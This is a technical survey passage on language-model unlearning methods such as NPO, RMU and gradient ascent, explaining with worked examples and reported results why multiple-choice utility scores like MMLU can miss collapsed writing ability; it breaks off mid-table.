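# Capability costs of language model unlearning that standard utility scores miss

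## What unlearning does to a model and how its cost is usually scored

Machine unlearning changes a trained large language model's weights so that it no longer has or shows some chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. The knowledge might be a private person's biography, the text of a novel, or the steps for rebuilding a virus. Developers specify the target with a forget set, the examples whose knowledge or influence they want to remove. Most also use a retain set, examples that help preserve the rest of the model's behaviour. The model's utility is everything it should still do well afterwards. Researchers usually measure utility with multiple-choice exams, but a model can score tolerably on those even when its written answers have become much worse.

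In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, for example, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) used a method called NPO to unlearn biosecurity knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model from Meta. They asked the unlearned model about a risk of synthesizing RNA virus genomes. Given four options, it chose D when the right answer was B, which counts as successful forgetting. When it had to write an answer, it produced "@nate@nate@nate@nate@nate". The model scored 46 per cent on MMLU, the most common utility test, where random guessing would score about 25 per cent. That score indicates damage, but not that the model would answer a question with gibberish.

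### Why developers remove knowledge

The oldest motive for unlearning is privacy. Language models memorize parts of their training data, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the NPO method, mentions social security numbers among the things a model may repeat. European and Californian law gives people a right to have such data deleted. Copyright raises a similar problem, since a model can reproduce passages from memorized books. The Harry Potter novels have become a standard test case.

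A newer aim of unlearning is to remove hazardous knowledge. Developers normally train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a clever prompt can bypass a refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a model without the knowledge is safer, because an attacker who gets past its refusals still finds nothing useful. They also concede that unlearning inherently reduces what a model can do, and that removing cybersecurity knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to vetted specialists.

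How hard unlearning is depends on the motive. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider privacy the most viable use, because a deletion request concerns specific, identifiable data. A dangerous capability has no such clear boundary. Much of the science behind it also has beneficial uses, and a model may reconstruct the removed knowledge from harmless knowledge it kept.

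The cleanest way to unlearn data is to retrain the model without it, and the retrained model is in theory the ideal reference point for other methods. But retraining is rarely practical for large models. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) cites the computation required and the need for the whole training set. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) adds that it is hard to find every passage about a given subject in such a large corpus. Researchers have therefore developed many approximations that require less computation. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers published since 2021.

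### Next-token probabilities and logits

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(v \mid s) = \frac{e^{u_v}}{\sum_{w} e^{u_w}}$$

Here $s$ is the text so far and $u_v$ is the logit of token $v$. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves them unchanged. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as likely.

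In open-ended generation, the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and computes a new distribution from the longer text. An early bad token can therefore spoil what follows. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token.

The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it:

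$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The prediction loss is $-\log p(y \mid x)$, which is small when the model assigns the answer a high probability. Ordinary training lowers this loss. At each step, the model predicts the next token from the reference answer's preceding tokens, not from text it generated, so it can assign a fairly high probability to a correct answer and still write something else when it generates text itself.

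### The objective and its forget losses

Most unlearning methods adjust the weights $\theta$ to minimize a sum of two terms:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_{\mathrm f}(\theta; \mathcal D_{\mathrm f}) + \lambda\, \ell_{\mathrm r}(\theta; \mathcal D_{\mathrm r})$$

The forget loss $\ell_{\mathrm f}$ applies to the forget set $\mathcal D_{\mathrm f}$, the retain loss $\ell_{\mathrm r}$ applies to the retain set $\mathcal D_{\mathrm r}$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of preservation relative to forgetting.

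The simplest retain loss is the ordinary prediction loss on retain-set answers. A common alternative penalizes the difference between the unlearned model's next-token distribution and the original model's, measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This constrains the whole distribution, not just the probability of the reference answer. Li and colleagues developed CUT, a forerunner of RMU that penalizes changes in the model's internal activations on retain text.

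Every form of retain loss applies directly only to the text it is computed on. The retain set in the TOFU benchmark holds questions and answers about invented authors. For hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues used Wikipedia text because they found that training on retain text too close to the forget set restored the unwanted knowledge. Neither collection contains much conversation, step-by-step arithmetic or refusals, so the model keeps those skills only to the extent that preserving its behavior on the retain text happens to preserve them too.

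Methods differ most in the forget loss. Fan and colleagues sort twelve of them into families, and they call the first divergence-driven optimization, because its losses drive the model's outputs on forget text away from the original's. Gradient ascent (GA) simply reverses training:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb E_{(x,y)\in\mathcal D_{\mathrm f}}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Minimizing this pushes the probability of the forget-set answers toward zero. The logarithm has no lower bound, so the push never stops, and a model trained too long this way collapses into gibberish. Gradient difference, or GradDiff, adds ordinary training on the retain set. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, write it as

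$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{diff}} = -L(\mathcal D_{\mathrm f}) + L(\mathcal D_{\mathrm r})$$

where $L$ is the average prediction loss. It pushes forget-set answers down while pulling retain-set answers up.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) puts a brake on gradient ascent:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)\in\mathcal D_{\mathrm f}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

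The reference probability $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ comes from the original model, and $\beta$ is a constant. NPO pushes each forget-set answer below its original likelihood and eases off as the answer becomes unlikely. Zhang and colleagues show that its gradient on each example equals gradient ascent's multiplied by the weight

$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta} + p_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

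NPO multiplies the gradient ascent update by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks toward 0 as the answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. When the answer is a thousand times less likely, the update is 0.2 per cent of gradient ascent's at $\beta = 1$, but about two thirds of it at $\beta = 0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Fan and colleagues tuned $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. Even in that range the weight can become small, because it depends on the probability of the whole passage, which can fall by dozens of orders of magnitude. The variant SimNPO drops the reference model and divides the log-probability by the length of the answer.

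Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works inside the model. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which produces activations, long lists of numbers that later layers read. RMU's forget loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb E_{x\in\mathcal D_{\mathrm f}}\left[\left\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,\mathbf u \right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $M_\theta(x)$ stands for the activations at a chosen intermediate layer, $\mathbf u$ is a random vector and $c$ sets its size. It pushes the activations on forget text toward a vector that carries no information about the subject. The forerunner CUT had steered them in a more meaningful direction, which Li and colleagues computed by contrasting prompts that cast the model as a novice and as an expert. Fan and colleagues group RMU and its relatives under the name representation misalignment.

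Rejection-based unlearning gives the model something definite to answer. The "I don't know" method (IDK) pairs each forget-set question with a refusal drawn from a list of 100 phrasings and trains on the pair:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{IDK}} = \mathbb E_{x\in\mathcal D_{\mathrm f},\,y\in\mathcal D_{\mathrm{IDK}}}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This pushes the model toward refusing forget-set questions. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a technique borrowed from training on human preferences, compares a refusal $y_w$ with the true answer $y_l$:

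$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

with $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. DPO pushes the refusal to gain likelihood relative to the true answer, measured from where the original model stood. Deleting the $y_w$ term gives NPO.

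Yuan and colleagues call the rejection methods targeted and the others untargeted. Untargeted methods such as gradient ascent, NPO and RMU specify no replacement answer, so "@nate" repeated five times satisfies NPO's forget loss as well as a polite evasion would. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) observe that models unlearned without a defined output tend to produce random tokens. Training on refusals avoids this, but Liu and colleagues warn that the refusals must stay within the unlearning target, or users will get them on other topics too.

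### The usual tests

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) lists MMLU, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and ARC as benchmarks that earlier work commonly uses to measure utility. Unlearning studies usually use all four in multiple-choice form.

MMLU has roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Unlearning papers typically use it to detect collateral damage, as *ICCU* (2026) does. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common false beliefs. HellaSwag tests whether it can choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and ARC contains school science questions. Fan and colleagues also use MathQA, a set of multiple-choice math word problems.

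To score MMLU, the evaluator gives the model each question with its options, compares the logits of the tokens A, B, C and D, and takes the highest as the model's answer, ignoring all other tokens. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) states that its MMLU accuracy comes from this selection, not from open-ended generation.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, uses the same format to measure forgetting. Its questions cover knowledge useful for biological, cyber and chemical attacks, and a successfully unlearned model should score near 25 per cent, the accuracy expected from guessing. Li and colleagues describe 4,157 questions; the current version has 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU*. The standard protocol, as in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), reports two accuracies, WMDP for forgetting and MMLU for utility.

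Other tests require the model to write. In MT-Bench, the model replies over several turns of conversation, and a second language model, called an LLM judge, grades the replies. IFEval uses a program to check whether the model follows instructions such as a length limit. GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems, and the model must produce its own answers, normally after working through the steps.

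Singh and colleagues use AlpacaEval, a collection of open-ended user requests, to compute a win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the unlearned model's answer to the original model's. A rate of 50 per cent means no overall preference. *Learning What to Forget* treats a rate far below 50 per cent as a failure but does not penalize a rate above it, since that may reflect a real improvement or noise in the judging.

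For TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all 200 authors and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. The benchmark's model utility score combines three measurements on each of three question sets: the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world.

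One measurement is the probability of the correct answer. For the invented authors, this is the answer's probability adjusted for length; for the other two sets, it is the correct answer's share of the probability among several listed choices. Another is ROUGE-L recall, which finds the longest sequence of words that the model's written answer and the reference share in the same order, and divides its length by the length of the reference. Surplus text after a correct answer costs nothing on this measure. The last is the truth ratio,

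$$R = \frac{\text{average length-adjusted probability of several wrong answers}}{\text{length-adjusted probability of a paraphrased correct answer}}$$

which enters the score as $\max(0, 1-R)$.

The final score is the harmonic mean of the nine resulting numbers. Maini and colleagues chose it so that one very low value would noticeably lower the score. Eight values of 0.9 and one of 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.48.

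That guards against a collapse on one measure, but it does not make the measures comparable. *TULIP* (2026) argues that unlearning shifts the probabilities of retained answers, which alone can raise the score even when the written answers stay the same or get worse. An unlearned model can then outscore the original, which makes no sense if the score measures retained knowledge. *TULIP* cites a case of this and uses only the average ROUGE-L recall.

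### Which methods faced which tests

Earlier work used different utility tests for different unlearning methods. The table below lists the benchmarks used for each method, following the taxonomy of Fan and colleagues. In MUSE, the model unlearns news articles or Harry Potter text, and ROUGE is used to score its answers about what it should retain. WHP, short for "Who's Harry Potter", also targets the novels, while PKU-SafeRLHF and Circuit Breakers concern harmful replies.

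| Method | Family | Multiple-choice utility | Written-answer utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Divergence | none | PKU-SafeRLHF |
| NPO | Divergence | none | TOFU |
| SimNPO | Divergence | WMDP | TOFU, MUSE |
| NPO+SAM | Divergence | WMDP | MUSE |
| NPO+IRM | Divergence | WMDP | MUSE |
| RMU | Representation | WMDP | WMDP |
| RR | Representation | Circuit Breakers | Circuit Breakers |
| RMU+LAT | Representation | WMDP, WHP | WMDP |
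| TAR | Representation | WMDP | none |
| ELM | Rejection | WMDP, WHP | WMDP, WHP |
| DPO | Rejection | TOFU | TOFU |
| IDK+AP | Rejection | TOFU | TOFU |

Each entry names the unlearning task. For example, "WMDP" in a utility column means that a model was tested on a benchmark such as MMLU or MT-Bench after unlearning WMDP's subjects. Several of the methods listed are variants of those described above. NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM, RMU+LAT and TAR add protection against attacks that restore the forgotten knowledge. RR changes the direction of the activations without steering them toward a random vector, ELM trains the model to imitate the original model prompted to act as a novice, and IDK+AP adds a term that protects normal answers on the retain set.

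Nine of the twelve methods have entries in both columns, but coverage is thinner for hazardous knowledge. Seven methods have a utility test on WMDP, and for four of them (SimNPO, NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM and TAR) that test was multiple-choice only. SimNPO and the two NPO variants were given written tests, but only after forgetting invented authors, news or novels. Each unlearning run produces its own weights, so good prose from a model that has forgotten news articles is weak evidence about how well a model writes after forgetting virology.

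Listing NPO under written answers also overstates how much its evaluation relied on them. Zhang and colleagues used TOFU's model utility score, and six of its nine numbers come from the probabilities of answers that the benchmark supplies, not from text the model wrote.

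## What a multiple-choice score can and cannot detect

A model can lose the ability to write and still pass a multiple-choice exam, because the evaluator never has it write anything. The reasoning behind this claim has three premises:

1. A multiple-choice score depends only on which of a few option letters has the highest logit.
2. Unlearning can preserve the order of those letters while moving probability to other tokens.
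3. Users receive written text, which the model produces from its whole vocabulary, one token after another.

If all of these are true, a model can keep its multiple-choice score even if the text it generates breaks down. The statements about scoring and users only describe how evaluators and chatbots work. Whether unlearning preserves the ranking of the answer letters while damaging the rest of the model's output has to be tested, and the answer differs between methods.

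### A worked example

Suppose a four-option question ends with "Answer:" and B is correct. The original model gives the letters A to D logits of 10, 12, 9 and 8, and gives every other token a much lower logit. Unlearning lowers the logits of all four letters by 15 and raises the logit of a meaningless token to 20.

| Token | Logit before | Logit after | Share among the four letters, before and after | Probability over the whole vocabulary, after |
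|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −5 | 11% | 1 in 72 billion |
| B | 12 | −3 | 83% | 1 in 10 billion |
| C | 9 | −6 | 4% | 1 in 200 billion |
| D | 8 | −7 | 2% | 1 in 530 billion |
| Junk | very low | 20 | not counted | almost 100% |

The evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters, finds that B has the highest, and marks the question correct. If the model instead sampled its next token from its full vocabulary, it would write B about once in 10 billion attempts and junk the rest of the time.

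No change to the tens of thousands of other tokens could alter that result. The values for the letters themselves can also shift somewhat without changing it. In the example, A trails B by 2, so unlearning could raise A by 1.9 relative to B and the model would still get the question right.

Some finer measures have the same weakness. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a model has drifted from the original by comparing the two models' four letter logits, after subtracting each model's average from its logits. That distance is exactly zero in the worked example.

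MMLU scoring also uses only one next-token distribution per question, the one for the answer letter. A 200-token chat reply depends on 200 distributions in a row. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of derailing the reply, the probability that none of them does is $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$. At 0.1 per cent per token, it is 0.82. The same 1 per cent fault would lower an MMLU score by at most one percentage point if the evaluator made the model write a single letter, and would not lower it if the evaluator ranked the options.

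This arithmetic assumes that the risk of an error is the same at each token and that the text never recovers from one. Models sometimes do recover, but one error can also make the next more likely.

### What happened to the letters in real models

Fan and colleagues compared the logits of the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct with those of its NPO and RMU versions on the WMDP questions, both for the four option letters and for each model's four highest-ranked tokens. NPO had pushed the logits of all four letters close to zero and made them nearly identical. Its top four tokens were meaningless and had much higher logits than the top tokens of the other two models. RMU kept the letters' logits in roughly their original range but changed their order.

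Only differences between logits count, and NPO left the answer letters' logits far below those of the junk tokens. Both unlearned models do badly on WMDP, as intended, but for different reasons. On the question about RNA virus genomes, both chose D, but the NPO model repeated "@nate" while the RMU model wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone", which is recognizably English but doesn't answer the question. The original model had written the correct option in full.

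Fan and colleagues made this comparison on forget-set questions, where the model is supposed to fail. NPO had also flattened the differences between the letters on those questions, so the letters did not keep their order as they do in the worked example. One would have to infer that junk also outranks the letters on MMLU questions, where NPO's accuracy stays well above guessing.

Ling and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They used several methods to unlearn WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material from Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model. In one test, they inserted content related to the unlearned material into MMLU questions without changing the correct answers. For 500 of these questions, they had each model write out its answer and computed the log-probability of the full correct answer. In a separate test on TruthfulQA, they used an entailment model to check whether written answers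 implied the reference answers.

| Zephyr-7B-β | MMLU, letters (%) | TruthfulQA, written (%) | Perturbed MMLU, letters (%) | Perturbed MMLU, written (ROUGE-L, %) | Log-probability of correct answer text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.1 | 34.8 | 61.1 | 15.00 | −3.52 |
| GA | 27.0 | 0.0 | 26.2 | 0.00 | −435.88 |
| GradDiff | 50.8 | 0.0 | 47.3 | 0.00 | −673.02 |
| RMU | 56.5 | 34.5 | 52.6 | 15.25 | −8.30 |
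| RMU+LAT | 57.5 | 34.8 | 46.7 | 9.87 | −39.81 |

GradDiff behaves as the worked example predicts. Its MMLU score fell by about seven points and was still twice the level of guessing, but its written answers shared essentially no words with the correct ones. A log-probability of −673 corresponds to a probability of about $10^{-292}$. RMU+LAT had almost the same letter accuracy on the perturbed questions (46.7 per cent against GradDiff's 47.3), but its written answers kept about two thirds of the original model's overlap with the correct ones.

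ROUGE-L is a crude measure here because a sound model can word an answer differently or add to it, and even the original model scored 15. A score of zero is much less ambiguous. The inserted content places these questions close to the forgotten subjects, so they may exaggerate the damage elsewhere. But GradDiff also scored zero on the TruthfulQA questions, which had no such insertions.

MMLU can also rank two damaged models in the wrong order. Ling and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B and included JensUn, a method from Singh and colleagues that trains the model to answer "No idea" and uses a bounded loss. JensUn's MMLU score fell from 72.9 to 26.1 per cent, about the level of guessing, while GradDiff's fell to 53.1. But JensUn gave better written answers on TruthfulQA, scoring 20.0 to GradDiff's 12.0, against 34.9 for the original model.

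Singh and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement when they unlearned facts about five historical events from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The models unlearned with SimNPO and JensUn both scored 57.7 per cent on MMLU, two points below the original, but when an LLM judge read their replies, SimNPO's win rate was 10 per cent and JensUn's was 48 per cent. They report MMLU mainly for comparison with earlier papers and advise against using it to measure utility, because ranking the options favours models that no longer write fluently.

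### A model that passed MMLU with a perplexity of two billion

An earlier paper, *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024), had found signs of the problem. It tested RMU and LLMU on Zephyr-7B-β and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. LLMU combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a KL penalty on the retain set. One forget set was WMDP's biology and cybersecurity text, and the other was a large collection of Wikipedia articles on biology, used to simulate removing a whole field.

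The researchers saved the model at intervals during training and searched for a checkpoint with accuracy below 20 per cent on the forgotten subject, MMLU above 50 per cent, and an MT-Bench score above 5 out of 10. Finding one took about ten training runs for each combination of model, method and forget set. They then measured the chosen checkpoints' perplexity on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages.

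Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model gives the actual next token a probability of one in eight, taking the geometric mean. Taking the logarithm turns the published figures back into average losses:

| Model | Perplexity | Average loss per token | Increase over the original |
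|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, original | 7.90 | 2.07 | |
| Zephyr, LLMU, Wikipedia biology | 2.13 billion | 21.48 | 19.41 |
| Zephyr, LLMU, WMDP | 30,300 | 10.32 | 8.25 |
| Zephyr, RMU, Wikipedia biology | 10.3 | 2.33 | 0.27 |
| Zephyr, RMU, WMDP | 8.49 | 2.14 | 0.07 |
| Llama, original | 13.6 | 2.61 | |
| Llama, LLMU, Wikipedia biology | 2,870 | 7.96 | 5.35 |
| Llama, LLMU, WMDP | 25.7 | 3.25 | 0.64 |
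| Llama, RMU, Wikipedia biology | 38.6 | 3.65 | 1.04 |
| Llama, RMU, WMDP | 16.5 | 2.80 | 0.19 |

Zephyr's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over them would have an average loss of 10.4 and a perplexity of 32,000. The Zephyr model that had unlearned biology had a far higher loss and perplexity, so on much of the web text it must have put high probability on the wrong tokens, as the model in the worked example does with its junk token.

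The average does not show how widely this damage spread. If one token in five had a loss of 99 and the rest were unchanged, the average would also be about 21.5. Losses that large are plausible, since Ling and colleagues tested a GradDiff model whose loss averaged 673 over a single answer. Some web pages are about biology, so part of the increase may come from text that resembles the forget set.

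The perplexity figure is weak evidence about chat quality. The same Zephyr model had to score above 5 on MT-Bench to be chosen, so a judge must have found many of its replies at least passable. After LLMU unlearned WMDP from Llama, perplexity rose from 13.6 to 25.7, while the MT-Bench score fell from 8.07 to 5.17 and MMLU from 65.1 to 51.2 per cent. Judged by perplexity, this model was damaged far less than the Zephyr one, yet its MT-Bench score was barely above the same threshold.

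One reason is that perplexity, like the training loss, measures how well the model predicts human-written text, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. The web pages also lack the question-and-answer format in which people use chat models, and unlearning can damage behaviour in one format more than in the other.

An MT-Bench average above 5 doesn't rule out serious damage either. If a model normally averages 7 and three in ten of its replies fall to the lowest grade of 1, its average is still 5.2. Doshi and Stickland also used MMLU and MT-Bench to select the checkpoints, so any model that failed those tests would not have appeared in the results. Good scores on them are therefore weak evidence that a model is undamaged.

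Their multiple-choice scores probably come from a stricter procedure than ranking the answer letters. Some accuracies on the forgotten subjects are as low as 1 per cent, far below guessing, and they list accuracy on answered questions separately, so they evidently counted missing answers as errors. If they scored MMLU the same way, the Zephyr model could still write the right letter for about half the questions. The damage would then be in other contexts, and a one-letter test would miss it however it was scored.

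*PreUnlearn* (2026) tests whether knowledge is lost as perplexity rises. After gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, multiple-choice accuracy on questions about three groups of Wikipedia passages fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points. Ranking the groups by increase in perplexity gives the same order. The test covers only one model and one method, and it measures knowledge rather than how well the model writes.

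### When MMLU does fall

MMLU scores often do reflect the damage. In a study of quantization (storing weights at lower precision), Fan and colleagues tested unlearned models at full precision, taking the highest-ranked option as the answer. Their NPO model scored 0.46 and their RMU model 0.60. Doshi and Stickland measured 0.651 for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct in their own set-up. Guessing would score 0.25, so NPO lost nearly half of the original's advantage over guessing, and RMU lost about an eighth.

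An evaluator who saw those numbers would have good reason to distrust the NPO model. NPO and RMU are hard to call similar on MMLU, where they differ by 14 points, though Fan and colleagues describe their multiple-choice utility as similar across MMLU, TruthfulQA and MathQA. The case for written tests is stronger where the multiple-choice scores do match, as with SimNPO and JensUn in the experiments of Singh and colleagues.

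*Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) reports that after unlearning BBC news articles, models had an MMLU accuracy of 0.000 with gradient ascent and 0.21 with gradient difference. Ranking the four answer letters always yields a choice, and even a model that picks A every time gets roughly a quarter of the questions right, so this method could not plausibly produce a zero over thousands of questions. The zero suggests that the model's written output was scored instead, or that the scoring was faulty. Other examples in the paper support the first explanation, since the gradient ascent model returned empty replies to questions about news it was supposed to remember.

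The zero is therefore evidence that a written version of MMLU can expose a model that has stopped writing, but not that ranking the options would have done so. Written scoring also makes results near 0.25 harder to interpret. A model that answers half the questions and gets half of those right scores 0.25, as does one that guesses on every question. The best method Wan and colleagues tested scored 0.26, which could reflect either behavior.

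Gradient ascent on its own can reduce MMLU to chance or lower it by only a few points. When Singh and colleagues used it to remove the historical facts from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MMLU fell from 59.6 to 23.4 per cent. When they removed knowledge of ten public figures from Phi-3-Mini, it fell only from 63.4 to 57.2 per cent. Both models were useless for conversation, with win rates of zero and 1 per cent respectively. Because the experiments used different models and different data, the comparison cannot explain why only Phi-3-Mini still ranked the correct answer letter first on most questions.

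Milder unlearning often has no noticeable effect on MMLU scores. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) reports scores for Llama-3 models of three sizes after they unlearned 20 of TOFU's fictional authors through a range of methods. Nearly every model scored within 0.02 of the original. The exception was one variant of NPO, which lowered the largest model's score from 0.670 to 0.553. The paper concludes that unlearning leaves MMLU essentially intact. This is true of the score, but the models' writing may still be damaged, since much larger failures elsewhere have lowered the score by only a few points.

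The same paper also reports results after a further training step meant to stop the models from relearning what they had forgotten. On the smallest model, this step lowered the MMLU scores of three methods to between 0.256 and 0.287, close to guessing. JensUn's score held up on the smallest model but collapsed to 0.235 on the largest. MMLU does detect damage this severe, and developers should take such drops seriously.

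Even then, a score near chance does not prove that the knowledge is gone. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) describes a model whose weights take only three values. The model scored 22.97 per cent on MMLU, but it had answered "A" to 13,852 of the 14,042 questions, so the score could not show what it knew. The paper switched to comparing the length-adjusted probabilities of the full answer texts. This avoids the bias towards one letter, but it still only ranks the listed answers, so junk outside the list would not affect the score.

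*Crossing the Margin Cliff* and that ternary model suggest that a fall in MMLU is stronger evidence of damage than a steady score is of preserved capability. A clear fall means something has gone wrong, though the evaluator should check the distribution of answer letters before attributing it to lost knowledge. A steady score means only that the model still tends to rank the right option first. *Learning What to Forget* interprets MMLU in this one-sided way and adds a win rate and checks for repetitive text, because task scores alone would not reveal degenerate writing.

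A small change to the scoring, recording the log-probability of the correct letter over the whole vocabulary, would catch the failure in the worked example. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) records this value, though it studies deliberately damaged models, not unlearning. The value falls when probability moves away from the four letters, even if the letters keep their order. In the worked example, it would drop from −0.19 to −23 while accuracy stayed the same.

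The measure needs the original model as a baseline, because even an undamaged chat model may begin with "The answer is" and therefore give the bare letter a low probability. It still examines only one position in the text, so it can miss a model that writes the right letter and becomes incoherent in the next sentence.

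## Loss of fluency and coherence

Text is fluent if it is well formed, and coherent if its parts also connect logically and it addresses the prompt. Unlearning can damage either fluency or coherence. Some unlearned models write nothing or repeat one word indefinitely, while others write clear English about the wrong subject. A test that detects one of these failures often misses another.

### Kinds of bad output

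The simplest failure is a blank, like the empty replies of the gradient ascent model that Wan and colleagues tested.

An unlearned model can repeat a single word or a whole sentence. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.2 1B forget a tenth of TOFU's invented authors. When asked about the professions of one author's parents, the model wrote "always" over and over. In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave unlearned models the opening "Carcinogens increase the risk of cancer". After RMU, Gemma-2-2B listed tobacco smoke, asbestos and radiation as the most common carcinogens, then wrote the same fluent, on-topic sentence again and again.

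Other models scramble their words. Llama-3.1-8B, also after RMU, continued a sentence about viral replication with "and the virus the is being" and more jumbled small words. After ELM, which trains a model to imitate a novice, the output on the same prompt was readable English, but it included "blah blah blah" and a statement that the model would talk about "[insert random topic here]" instead.

A fluent, relevant reply can also fail by revealing a fact the model was supposed to forget. Li, Wang and colleagues call this spurious unlearning.

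### Failure on the forget set and failure elsewhere

Evaluators usually count gibberish as success on forget-set questions. The "always" reply scored 0.00, the best possible result, on all three TOFU measures that Li, Wang and colleagues used for forgetting. Singh and colleagues tell their LLM judge to expect random or repeated tokens and to mark such replies as lacking the answer. This rule is right for detecting leaks, but it scores a readable reply that lacks the answer no higher than gibberish.

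JensUn trains the model to repeat "No idea" until the output is as long as the original answer. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer could easily use a filter to turn this output into a proper refusal.

The damage matters more when it reaches other prompts, where it can also make unlearning look more successful than it was. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, made models forget well-known people and then asked for answers spelled out character by character. On Mistral-7B, NPO lowered the probability of the correct spelled-out answer by 79.5 per cent for the forgotten people and by 71.6 per cent for people the model should have remembered. Most of the apparent forgetting was therefore a general loss of the ability to answer in that format. On Llama-3-8B, the corresponding falls were 17.3 and 5.3 per cent, so the model forgot less but more selectively.

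The *CRISP* prompts fall between these cases. They are requests for harmless text about subjects that also appear in the forget set, such as infection and malware. A nonsensical response is a loss for users, even though the prompt is close to the unlearning target.

### Why gradient ascent collapses

The gradient ascent loss has no lower bound, because it is $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the forget-set answer. Lowering $p$ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 reduces the loss by 4.6. Lowering it to 1 in a million reduces the loss by another 4.6, although the model already almost never gave the answer.

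The gradient shows how strong the push is at each stage. For one target token $y$ and any other token $v$,

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial u_y} = 1 - p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial u_v} = -p_v$$

where $u$ again stands for the logits. A gradient ascent step lowers the target's logit in proportion to $1-p_y$ and raises each other logit in proportion to that token's probability. The absolute values of these gradients add up to $2(1-p_y)$. The total is 0.2 when the target has a probability of 0.9, and 1.998 when it has a probability of 0.001.

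In ordinary training, the updates shrink as the model learns the answer. Gradient ascent reverses their direction, so they grow as the model forgets and then stay near their maximum size. The weights that produce the forgotten answer also help produce other text, so continued large updates eventually damage that text too.

Adding a retain loss does not remove the problem. The retain loss cannot fall below zero, but the forget loss can fall without limit, so it can eventually outweigh any finite damage to the retain text. Singh and colleagues say this is why GradDiff also produces gibberish. Li, Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that the gradient ascent term comes to dominate GradDiff's updates.

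Fluency can collapse abruptly. Singh and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove knowledge of ten public figures from Phi-3-Mini, testing three learning rates, which set the size of each update. In the table, accuracy is measured on fill-in-the-blank questions. For the forget set, a fact counts as remembered if any rewording of the question drew it out. A lower repetition score means the text is more repetitive.

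| Learning rate | Forgotten people, accuracy (%) | Related knowledge, accuracy (%) | MMLU (%) | Repetition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.0 | 59.6 | 63.4 | 708 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 73.3 | 40.4 | 63.2 | 708 |
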